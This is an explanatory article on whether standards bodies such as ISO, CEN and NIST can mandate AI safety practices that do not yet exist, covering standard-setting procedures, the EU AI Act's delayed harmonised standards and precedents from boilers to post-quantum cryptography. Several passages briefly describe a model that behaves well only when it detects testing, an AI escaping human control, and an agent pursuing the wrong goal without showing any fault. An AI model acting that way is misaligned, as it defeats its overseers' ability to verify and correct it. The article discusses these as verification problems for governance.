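# Can Standards Bodies Mandate AI Safety Practices That Are Still Undeveloped?

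## What standards bodies do, and the objection to relying on them for AI safety

Technical standards are written agreements on how to make, measure or manage something. Some make products compatible, such as a standard railway gauge that lets track from two factories join up. Others protect people who never buy the product, for instance by limiting pollution. Legislators often refer to standards when they regulate a technology, because the specialists who write standards know details that legislators do not. The European Union did this in its law on artificial intelligence (AI).

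People disagree about whether the arrangement can work for the hardest safety problems in AI. Standards usually describe what a field already does well, but for some of these problems nobody yet has a method good enough to standardize.

### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued in 2004. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi, quotes the definition in full. A standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It provides "rules, guidelines, or characteristics for activities or their results" for many people to use repeatedly, and aims at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". A company's own safety policy, however good, does not meet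 this definition because no recognised body has approved it.

A note beneath the definition matters more for the dispute over AI. In the text reproduced by HZN, Croatia's national standards body, it reads, "Standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". ISO (1976) made this a requirement in the definition itself, so a document that was not based on consolidated results was not a standard. The requirement is now only advice, but the expectation has lasted half a century.

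Roberts and Ziosi call ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union the "Big Three" standards bodies. ISO alone maintained almost 25,000 standards in 2023, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (2023). ISO and IEC work through national members, such as the British Standards Institution, and share a committee on AI, SC 42. According to ISO, that committee's work includes standards on data quality for machine learning and on assessing how well a system classifies items. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, also write AI standards. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standards that will support the EU's AI Act.

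### From proposal to publication

An ISO or IEC standard passes through six stages, set out in the current ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026. In the table, "participating members" are the national bodies that have signed up to do a committee's work.

| Stage | Document | How it passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, with experts promised by at least four or five of them | 12-week vote, sometimes 8 |
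| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus among the working group's experts | No fixed length |
| Committee | Committee draft | The chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus | 8 to 16 weeks of comment on each draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week vote |
| Approval | Final draft | Same thresholds as at enquiry | 6-week vote |
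| Publication | International Standard | ISO or IEC corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

Working groups do much of the technical writing. Their members serve as independent experts rather than representatives of their countries. According to ISO, they redraft until they are satisfied that they have "the best technical solution to the problem". Countries then comment on the draft, and the committee must answer every comment. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest, but it does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders must hear a persistent objector and try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they may proceed if they fail. At the enquiry stage, a country's vote against the draft counts only if the country gives technical reasons.

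At their default lengths, the three votes and a single round of comments take 38 weeks in total, excluding drafting. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one permitted extension of up to a year. ISO (2026) introduced this single deadline in the same reform that abolished the several different timetables committees previously worked to.

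ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI inside an organisation, went through the later stages under the older rules. The British public could comment on the enquiry draft until 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub website. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), came out on 22 September. ISO/IEC (2023) published the finished 51-page standard on 18 December, nearly a year after British comments closed. ISO/IEC's summary (2023) says an organisation that adopts the standard must set up, run and keep improving a system for managing its AI work. That makes it a process standard, which places duties on an organisation without prescribing what its product must be like.

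Within five years of a first edition's publication, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. Each confirmation can last up to twelve years, but the committee can reopen the text early if it thinks a change is necessary. Karnofsky's impression was that standards often take a very long time to form and come into wide use.

The procedure also makes some room for subjects that are not ready. A committee may study an emerging technology as a preliminary work item while it is "not yet sufficiently mature for processing to further stages", but the item lapses if it has not become a proposal within 24 months. When a subject is "still under development", the committee may instead publish a Technical Specification, a lesser document that goes through one eight-week ballot. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, and two of them may offer different technical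 solutions to the same problem. ISO and IEC therefore normally expect a subject to be mature before it becomes a full standard. A subject that used every allowance (two years of preliminary study, three of drafting, one of extension) would take about six years to reach its final vote.

### Alignment, and a problem without a solution

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because developers shape a modern model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Training produces a system that scored well during training. Its developers hope that it also pursues the goals they intended, and often it nearly does.

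Standards bodies get stuck on how to check that a model is safe. If a model behaves well in thousands of trial tasks, it may be pursuing the intended goal, or training may only have taught it to behave well when tested, and it would act differently otherwise. The test results are the same in both cases, and more tests of the same sort won't distinguish them if the model can tell a test from real work. A structural engineer can load a beam until it breaks and record the load, but there is no comparable test for a model more capable than the people examining it. One reader of Karnofsky's call wrote in a comment that "no one really knows how to verify that a (sufficiently-powerful) system is ...". Koen Holtman, a member of the European committee drafting standards for the AI Act, quoted and answered that comment.

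### The objection

Karnofsky had sketched what an AI safety standard might contain. Test whether the system can do a certain dangerous thing, using a certain method; if it can, don't deploy it until certain safety measures are in place. His sketch has literal blanks for the danger, the method and the measures, and he offers alignment techniques as an example of what might go in the last of them. The objection to relying on standards is, more or less, that nobody knows what to write in that blank. As an argument it runs:

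1. Standards record existing best practice, meaning the methods that practitioners broadly accept as the most effective ones known.
2. The long-term safety problems, such as aligning systems far more capable than their overseers, have no best practice.
3. So standards cannot help with those problems.

The conclusion can be read in two ways. The weak version is that a standard cannot contain the solution to alignment, which follows almost trivially because a committee cannot copy out a method that nobody has. The strong version is that standards can contribute nothing, either to finding the solution or to keeping people safe in the meantime. This version needs an extra assumption, that a standard helps only by containing the solution. That is far from obvious, since a committee could require developers to produce evidence of safety before release and leave them to work out how. Somebody can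 therefore accept both premises and still reject the strong conclusion.

"Do standards only record existing practice?" tests premise 1. "Which AI safety practices are developed and which are not" tests premise 2. "Requirements that do not depend on a known solution" and "Standards as a way for competitors to coordinate" examine whether the strong conclusion follows from the premises.

### Who has made it

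One of the clearer statements of the objection comes from Peter Cihon, an advocate of standards. His *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) argued for international AI standards, partly because they could help rival developers and states trust one another. When Cullen O’Keefe, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung renewed the call on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, Cihon replied there under the username pcihon. He welcomed the post but saw a key limitation of standards, that "it's difficult for them to influence the vanguard". He thought standards do the most good by spreading best practices from the leading developers to everyone else. This posed obvious though not insurmountable challenges for alignment, he thought, and using standards effectively there would be "a deviation from the common path in standardization".

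Cihon's concession differs slightly from the numbered argument. His concern is that practices spread from the leading developers to standards and then to everyone else, which would remain a problem even if somebody solved alignment tomorrow. The leading developers would have the method first, and the standard would reach them last, describing what they already did. Those same developers build the most capable systems, which worry alignment researchers most. A higher minimum standard is still worth having, particularly if many companies end up with dangerous systems, but it does little about the first of those systems. Roberts and Ziosi reached a similar view from interviews with standards experts, and think the traditional bodies should leave "leading-edge" technical questions to others.

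O'Keefe and his co-authors largely accept premise 1 as a description of what happens. They say that in the United States, loose networks of industry experts usually converge on a practice, a private standards body turns it into a standard, and the law may then adopt it. They also describe reliable alignment methods as something researchers hope to produce eventually, which is close to granting premise 2. They still conclude that the work should start early, because a respected body able to move quickly would take years to build, so nobody should count on being able to "tack on" standardisation once the solutions arrive. This argument answers the strong conclusion but not the weak one, and it depends on solutions arriving in a form that a committee can write down.

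The comments under O'Keefe and colleagues' post also contain the strong version of the objection. One commenter suspected that any developer who wanted to be safe would have to go beyond whatever the standards required, so complying with them would only be a distraction. Worse, the rules might slow the most responsible developers while the least responsible ignored them and won the race. Another participant replied by citing the web's protocols, common standards that let software from many makers work together. The discussion that followed came close to the critics' position, that standards could help with computer security, which was "more of a standard problem", but would probably distract from aligning a system with general human-level abilities. The web is a weak precedent here because its engineers could try a protocol, watch it fail and patch it, whereas a developer who loses control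 of a very capable system may not get a second attempt.

A third commenter called the scepticism valid and did not expect any standard to specify how to solve alignment, but supported the effort anyway. Standards might steer research towards useful questions, such as how a model works internally, or restrict a system's internet access to limit how quickly it could escape human control. They might also give governments a common basis for monitoring one another's AI development. None of these uses requires knowing how to align an AI system, but the commenter gave no example of a standard that had achieved any of them.

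Holtman drew on committee work to answer the verification problem. He argued that if experts cannot agree on any evidence-based way to show that a type of system is safe enough, the standard will give that system no way to comply. Where the law requires compliance, the developer then cannot sell it. So on his account, a standard can block a system even if the blank in Karnofsky's sketch stays empty. He added that under the AI Act, developers who cannot meet the standards have other legal ways to reach the market, though in his view all of them involve expert scrutiny. A standard's power to block a system therefore depends on the law behind it.

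## How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Neither ISO nor CEN can fine a company, search its offices or take its product off the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a specification for repeated use "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards bodies therefore cannot themselves mandate any safety practice, developed or undeveloped. A standard becomes binding only when somebody with power over the people it covers, such as a legislature, a large customer or a court, decides to use it.

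### Laws, customers and trade rules

The simplest route is for lawmakers to name the standard in a law or regulation, which American lawyers call incorporation by reference. An agency that wants safe boilers can require manufacturers to follow a published boiler code instead of writing its own, and the code then has the force of law. The US Congress used this method on a large scale in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which gave the Labor Department two years to turn existing voluntary standards into law without the usual public rule-making. The department adopted many trivial rules along with the useful ones, and in 1978 it revoked hundreds of provisions.

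A US federal agency can incorporate only a particular edition of a standard. If the standards body revises the text, the old edition remains law until the agency acts again. Rules for a technology that changes every few months are therefore delayed twice, first by the committee and then by the agency.

Customers can also make a standard binding. A bank might refuse to buy AI software from any supplier that lacks a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 AI management standard, and write the requirement into its contract. Governments do the same, but a public buyer in the EU that cites a standard in a tender must normally add "or equivalent" so that bidders can prove the same quality in another way. Contracts work quickly and need no legislation. But they bind only suppliers who want the sale, and buyers mostly ask for terms that protect themselves. People outside the contract have no say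 in its terms, even if they would suffer if a very capable system escaped its developer's control.

Trade law can bind governments to voluntary standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist or are nearly complete. Peru used this rule to challenge an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species. A voluntary international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body sided with Peru, so the voluntary standard prevailed over the EU regulation.

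The agreement excuses a government from using an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim, and gives "fundamental technological problems" as one possible reason. A government could therefore argue that it need not use an AI standard written before anyone understood the problem. The agreement covers goods, so it is unclear how far it applies to a model that customers use as an online service.

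### What a court can require

Courts can make a practice binding even if no standards body has written it down. In March 1928 two barges carrying coal from Virginia to New York sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them, including the *T.J. Hooper*, had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that had helped persuade others to take shelter. The tugs' owner was following industry custom, since only one tug line supplied its boats with radios.

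In 1932 Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, ruled against the owner anyway. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Strictly speaking, he found the tugs unseaworthy, but lawyers have since treated the case as setting a rule about negligence.

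The ruling weakens the objection to standards if "existing best practice" means whatever most of an industry does, because courts can require more than that. A developer that has followed every published standard may still lose in court, because judges generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care rather than as a complete defence.

But Hand's judgment depended on the precaution being available. A receiver suitable for a coastal tug was cheap and fairly reliable, and one competitor already supplied them. The precaution had been developed but not widely adopted. By the same reasoning, a court might find an AI developer negligent for skipping a test that a rival runs routinely, but it could not fault the developer for failing to use an alignment method that nobody has invented. A claimant could argue that releasing the system at all was careless, but judges rarely treat carrying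 on a lawful business as negligent in itself. Courts also mostly rule on harm that has already happened, and Hand gave his opinion four years after the barges sank.

### The presumption of conformity

The EU has used a more elaborate arrangement since 1985. Legislators set broad requirements in a law, for example that a product must be accurate or robust enough for its purpose. The European Commission then asks CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI to write the technical details by a deadline. They may decline, but if they accept and the finished standard covers what the law requires, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

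A company may ignore a harmonised standard and show some other way that it complies with the law, but it must then make the whole argument itself, to an authority that may disagree. Most companies prefer to follow the standard. In 2016, in a dispute over defective crushed rock supplied to an Irish builder, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them and companies don't have to follow them.

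The AI Act gives some companies an extra reason to want a standard. It sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. Most developers of high-risk systems outside regulated products may check their own compliance. But according to the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards, or an official substitute for them, covering the requirements. Otherwise they must bring in an outside assessor, so they have no cheaper option until the standards exist.

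### The AI Act's missing standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the high-risk rules. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of the dates below come from the implementation timeline in *AI Act*, a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

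| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | Official Journal publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
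| July 2026 | EU postpones the duties, days before most of them would have begun |
| October 2026 | Commission lists the first harmonised standard |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, would have started the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available. Without that confirmation, the duties would have begun in December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators dropped the confirmation requirement and kept those two dates.

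The European Parliament approved the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. Most of the original high-risk duties would have started six days later, on 2 August.

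The legislators gave the late standards as one reason for the postponement. Another was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that starting on time could raise companies' costs too far to justify the original date. They also faced political pressure from people who thought the Act too heavy for European industry. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who shares some of that criticism, thought the amendment did little to address it, writing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

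Even with the extra time, the committees had only one harmonised standard by the end of October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October the Commission announced the listing of EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management for organisations that provide high-risk AI systems. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* says the standard was published that summer, so it gained legal effect only some time after it was finished. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a process standard. The European Parliament briefing lists the rest of the requested standards as still in development.

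The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind that raise the alignment problem most sharply. It instead points developers to a code of practice, a voluntary document drawn up outside the standards bodies. Following the code does not give developers a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. EU legislators postponed duties for CV-sorting software because the standards were late, but the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which covers the most capable ones, began to apply on schedule in August 2025 without any standards.

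### Why the standards were late

There are at least three other explanations for why the committees recorded nothing, and most have better evidence than the objection that there was no best practice to record.

Standard-setting is slow whatever the subject. The Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). That average covers subjects from cybersecurity to construction products, many of which are well understood. The Commission gave the AI committee 23 months, until April 2025, which would have been ambitious even for a mature technology. At the average pace, a standard requested in May 2023 would arrive in May 2029, nine months after the last of the postponed duties begin. The quality management standard took about 41 months from request to listing, which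 is fast by comparison, assuming the Commission's average starts from roughly the same point.

CEN and CENELEC seem to have agreed that procedure was part of the problem. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures for the most delayed AI standards. The measures let small groups of experts finish drafts and allow publication after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual final vote. Skipping that vote saves time but does not address a shortage of knowledge.

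The timing of the Commission's requests also contributed to the delay. It asked for the high-risk standards 14 months before the Act was final, so the committee spent its first year drafting to match a law that legislators were still rewriting. The Commission updated its request in June 2025, after the first deadline had passed, which left two months for the remaining work. The delay in standards for general-purpose models is entirely the Commission's responsibility, because it has not yet asked CEN and CENELEC to write them.

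Disagreement over content is harder to measure, because committees mostly argue in private. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addresses this lack of openness. One disagreement visible from outside concerns ISO/IEC 42001, which Europe could not simply adopt as its quality management standard. The Commission's research centre had concluded that existing international AI standards dealt largely with risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. For example, a company may meet its own objectives while rejecting too many qualified women.

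The Act provides for this kind of problem. The Commission may bypass a harmonised standard on several grounds, including that it fails to address fundamental rights sufficiently. How many wrongly rejected applicants are too many is partly a question of values, so agreeing on a number may take years even where the error rate is easy to measure.

Copyright disputes can also hold up a finished standard in any field. Harmonised standards often reproduce ISO or IEC documents, which those bodies sell, while EU court rulings have pushed towards free public access. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes how the dispute over copyright kept standards based on ISO and IEC texts from reaching the Commission.

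The remaining explanation, immature practice, probably accounts for some of the delay but clearly not all of it. The best evidence for it is the order in which the work has come out. Quality management came first, and companies have been writing quality manuals to ISO standards since the 1980s. Accuracy and robustness are unfinished, and there a committee must settle how to measure performance and how much is enough, for systems as different as an exam marker and a surgical robot. This order is what one would expect if a lack of knowledge were causing the delay. But record-keeping was also unfinished, even though software engineers have kept automatic logs for decades.

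We can't learn much about alignment from any of these explanations. The late standards concern systems that sort CVs or score loan applications, and researchers have error rates, test data and years of argument about fairness to draw on for those. If a committee takes more than three years over such standards, that gives no reason to expect quick work on harder problems, but it is only weak evidence that the harder problems caused the delay.

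### When a law waits for its standards

Holtman, the European committee member, expected an unsolved safety problem to keep a system off the market. But in 2026 legislators postponed the duties because the standards were missing, so companies could go on selling their systems without meeting those duties.

The two outcomes start from different situations. Holtman had in mind a law already in force and a finished standard that gives one type of system no way to comply. In 2026 there was no finished standard, and the law had not yet taken effect. A gap in a standard may stop a product, while the absence of the whole standard is more likely to stop the law. An unsolved safety problem can lead to either outcome, depending on whether the committee publishes the standard with the gap or keeps working until it has filled it. Consensus procedures push committees to keep working, since hardly any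 manufacturer will vote for a text that bars its own product.

The Act did not require the postponement. Harmonised standards are optional, so companies could have tried to meet the requirements directly, as developers of general-purpose models have had to do. The legislators decided that this would cost too much. That political judgement was reasonable in the case of a small firm facing its first compliance assessment without guidance, but the same argument can be made whenever the standards are late again.

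Postponing the high-risk duties by sixteen months, to December 2027, also has a lasting effect because it gives companies more time to release products that may be exempt. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later makes a significant change to the design. The European Parliament and Council have clarified that one unit lawfully sold before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that releases a hiring tool in 2027, before the cut-off, can therefore keep selling it in 2029 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, provided the design stays the same. Stricter terms apply to systems meant for public authorities.

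A law that depends on a committee's output gives the committee's members some control over when the law begins. Companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and some of those companies would gain if the duties came later. There is no evidence that anyone deliberately stalled the AI work, and many firms want standards soon because they dislike uncertainty.

The Act gives the Commission a remedy that it has not yet used. If a standards body refuses a request, misses its deadline or delivers something inadequate, the Commission may adopt "common specifications", technical requirements of its own that carry the same presumption of conformity. It can do so only if no harmonised standard is in place or expected within a reasonable period, but the committees were still promising drafts. When the legislators explained the postponement, they listed delays in both the standards and the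 common specifications. That suggests slow committees were not the only cause, because the Commission had a way around them. It may have been reluctant to override the standards bodies, or its officials may have had no better idea than the committees what to write.

The standards bodies and much of industry want the Commission to use its power to write common specifications sparingly. CEN and CENELEC (2025) argued that such specifications should remain exceptional. A group of industry associations went further in a letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2025), warning of a "parallel structure" that would undermine the partnership between companies and public authorities. They were responding to a separate proposal to include the power in more product laws. The critics have a point, since the Commission employs far fewer specialists than industry can send to a committee. But if the Commission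 can never credibly write the rules itself, the committee faces few consequences for missing a deadline.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation. It had already listed slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers to trade within the EU, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, which represents workplace-safety interests in German standardisation. OpenForum Europe's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) gives further reasons for the change, including doubt about the legal status of harmonised standards and a poor fit with software. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised and, under certain conditions, allow wider use of outside technical specifications.

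The proposal would keep common specifications, which The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) calls "a back-up option when full standards are not ready". The Commission says this part clarifies a targeted fallback, so the proposal may widen the power to issue common specifications less than its opponents fear. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), from three organisations, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of smaller companies.

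The Commission expects its measures to cut the average from six years to four. Even four years would have been too slow for the AI Act's original timetable, because four years from May 2023 is May 2027, nine months after the high-risk duties were first due to start. AI can also change a great deal in that time. Four years before the Commission made its proposal, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

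The plan to let companies rely on "interim deliverables" may be the more useful change for unsettled subjects. These are partial results that would help companies show compliance while a committee finishes the full standard. A committee could, for example, publish what it knows about testing robustness and leave the disputed parts for later. This would leave less excuse for postponing a law, though it would not produce tests that do not yet exist. The Parliament and Council must still approve the proposal, and the AI Act's new deadlines may well arrive before it can help.

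## Do standards only record existing practice?

The objection to relying on standards assumes that they record existing best practice. The American boiler code fits that description well. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century in the United States. The worst explosion killed more than 1,100 people in 1865 aboard the *Sultana*, an overloaded Mississippi steamboat. In 1905 another wrecked a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58. Massachusetts issued legal rules for boilers two years later, other states wrote different ones, and manufacturers that sold in several states wanted a single set. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911, and its first boiler code is dated 1914.

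By then the committee had plenty to record. Insurers had inspected boilers since the 1860s and knew which plates and joints tended to fail. Even earlier, in the 1830s, the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had tested boilers with federal money and proposed regulations for steamboats. So the boiler code did follow practice, but engineers could have written a useful one decades earlier. Much of the delay came from trying to get states and manufacturers to agree.

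The note in Guide 2, as HZN reproduces it, is the rule that best supports the claim that standards only record existing practice, but it is looser than the claim. Under it, standards should be based on consolidated results, and best practice is only one kind of these. Mathematicians may prove a theorem, or physicists may settle a measurement, years before any company uses it. A committee could therefore follow Guide 2 fully and still write a standard for something nobody does yet.

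### Standards written before, during and after

Researchers sort standards by when they appear in a technology's life. *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* (Ho and O'Sullivan, 2015) reviews this literature and adopts three categories from earlier work by Sherif.

Anticipatory standards are written at the start of a technology's development and define the features that trial products will need. Bluetooth is one example. A group of companies published the first full specification in 1999, when there were hardly any Bluetooth products to describe. Early devices from different makers often failed to work together, and later versions fixed many of the faults.

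Participatory standards, also called enabling standards, develop alongside the products they cover. In 1997 rival manufacturers were selling two incompatible kinds of fast telephone modem. The following year, the International Telecommunication Union worked out a common design, V.90, while the technology was still improving.

Responsive standards come late and codify something that has already had some commercial success, as the boiler code did. Waiting this long can let incompatible systems spread. Ho and O'Sullivan mention television, where countries had built several transmission systems before anyone could agree on one.

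The categories overlap. The GSM standard for mobile phones, for example, was partly anticipatory and partly participatory. Still, the objection's first premise applies only to responsive standards, which were the norm until computing became a large industry. In *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, Byrne and Golder describe how the traditional standards bodies turned to anticipatory standards in the late 1980s, hoping to keep up with fast-growing technology and to guide the market as "change agents". The results were mixed, and ISO's network protocols, for instance, lost to the internet's. Ho and O'Sullivan warn that an anticipatory standard can accumulate irrelevant detail when nobody knows what users will want, so they recommend a minimum set of features.

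These examples are weaker evidence about AI safety than they seem, because nearly all of them are about compatibility. When a committee chooses a radio frequency or a message layout, the choice works largely because everyone adopts it, and several other choices would have worked as well. A safety committee doesn't have that freedom, because boilers with plates that are too thin will burst even if every manufacturer has agreed on the thickness.

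But some standards that safety researchers need can come early. Ho and O'Sullivan reproduce a table by the economist Gregory Tassey in which terminology and measurement standards help knowledge move from basic to applied research, long before a mass market exists. AI already has a vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which Roberts and Ziosi say defines concepts related to bias and fairness. A committee could also define "alignment", though it could not yet say how to measure it.

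### How committees handle unfinished subjects

Besides the Technical Specification, ISO has other lesser documents for subjects not ready for a full standard. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent need and requires agreement only among the experts in a working group or an outside organisation. ISO has traditionally given a PAS six years at most, after which the committee must turn it into a more permanent document or withdraw it. A Technical Report contains information but no requirements.

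Car safety shows how a committee can use these documents. Older standards dealt with faults, such as a broken sensor. But a driver-assistance system can cause a crash with every part working, for instance if its camera mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. In 2019 ISO published ISO/PAS 21448, which gave manufacturers a way to search for such situations and reduce the danger from them, since the committee could not list them all. Companies used it, and in 2022 ISO replaced it with a full standard that also covered higher levels of driving automation.

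ISO followed the same route with AI in road vehicles, publishing ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. For AI in general, Roberts and Ziosi mention two 2024 documents, a Technical Specification on treating unwanted bias and a Technical Report on functional safety. They question how far the bias specification applies to large language models, since it does not focus on them.

None of these documents has the standing of a full standard. In the EU, for example, a company that follows a Technical Specification gets no presumption of conformity. ISO lets committees write about immature subjects, but it marks the results as provisional.

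The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has two levels of ordinary standard, based on how well tested a design is. A design first becomes a Proposed Standard, which requires resolving the known technical problems but does not usually require a working version. To become an Internet Standard, the design needs at least two independent implementations that work together, along with wide and successful use. The IETF had three levels until 2011, when it merged the upper two.

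Engineers rarely wait for a standard to reach the higher level. TLS 1.3, which encrypts much of the traffic between browsers and websites, came out in 2018 as a Proposed Standard, and companies adopted it widely. David Clark, one of the IETF's early leaders, summed up its approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". Running code is a good test of whether two programs can exchange messages but a poor test of safety, because a program can run perfectly for years with a flaw that nobody has exploited. Two AI systems could likewise pass the same demonstration while sharing a hidden fault.

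### Two IEEE standards that aimed ahead

The IEEE, the professional engineering association, has tried to write standards for autonomous systems that go beyond what most products do. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard it approved in 2021, covers five groups of people who may need to understand a system: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. For each group, the standard defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

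The lowest levels for users require little more than good manuals and training material. At level 3, a user can ask why the system just did something and get a short explanation at once. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

Whether this was achievable in 2021 depends on the system. An engineer could build levels 3 and 4 into a simple robot that followed hand-written rules, since the robot could report which rule it had applied. For a large neural network, nobody could guarantee that an explanation matched the real cause of the behaviour. Chatbots now produce fluent explanations on request, which might satisfy the wording of the upper levels even when the explanations are false.

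However, the committee did not require the upper levels. It treated level 5 as the most a designer could achieve and let designers choose a level for each group after assessing the risks. IEEE 7001 is therefore a scale for measuring transparency. A customer or regulator can use it to specify what they want, including things few products offer, but the pressure to reach higher levels has to come from them.

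IEEE began work on 7009, a standard for fail-safe design, in 2017. In 2019, Cihon listed fail-safe standards among the efforts under way and thought they could reduce long-term risks if they drew funding away from unsafe methods. The finished standard came out in 2024. Its stated scope is a baseline of methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms, with procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong.

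Designers still have to invent a mechanism that suits their own system. This is manageable for a train, because a drop in air pressure can apply the brakes automatically and a stationary train is usually safe. A very capable AI agent that pursues the wrong goal may show no fault, so nothing would trigger the mechanism. Stopping it halfway through a task, such as moving a hospital's records, might also do harm. A committee can standardise the search for a safe state, but for some systems nobody knows whether one exists.

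### The post-quantum cryptography programme

The best counterexample to the first premise comes from NIST, the US standards agency. Public-key cryptography lets two parties who share no secret agree on a key while others listen, and lets anyone check who signed a document. Most of it has relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or solving a related problem, the discrete logarithm. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could solve both problems quickly.

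In December 2016, NIST called for cryptographic methods that would resist attacks by quantum computers. Hardly anyone used such methods outside experiments, so NIST had no best practice to record, but it could draw on existing research. Robert McEliece had proposed an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes in 1978, and cryptographers had worked since the 1990s on lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions.

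NIST left the choice of method open but defined the attacks a good one had to withstand. For agreeing on keys, the definition is a game. A referee creates a public key and uses it to encrypt a secret key. The attacker sees the encrypted message, together with either the real secret key or a random string, and has to guess which it is. The referee will decrypt any other message on request, up to 2⁶⁴ of them in NIST's version. The method is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly with a probability noticeably better than ½.

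NIST also set five strength categories, based on how much computing power a method had to withstand. A method in the lowest category had to be at least as hard to break as AES, a well-known cipher, with a 128-bit key. This let designers using quite different mathematics compete on the same terms.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST issues its call |
| November 2017 | Submissions close; NIST receives 82 and accepts 69 as complete |
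| January 2019 | 26 candidates enter the second round |
| July 2020 | Seven finalists and eight alternates enter the third round |
| July 2022 | NIST selects four methods and keeps four others under study |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| March 2025 | NIST selects a fifth method, HQC, as a backup |
| May 2026 | Nine further signature methods enter a third round of their own |
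| October 2026 | NIST publishes its final report on moving to the new standards |

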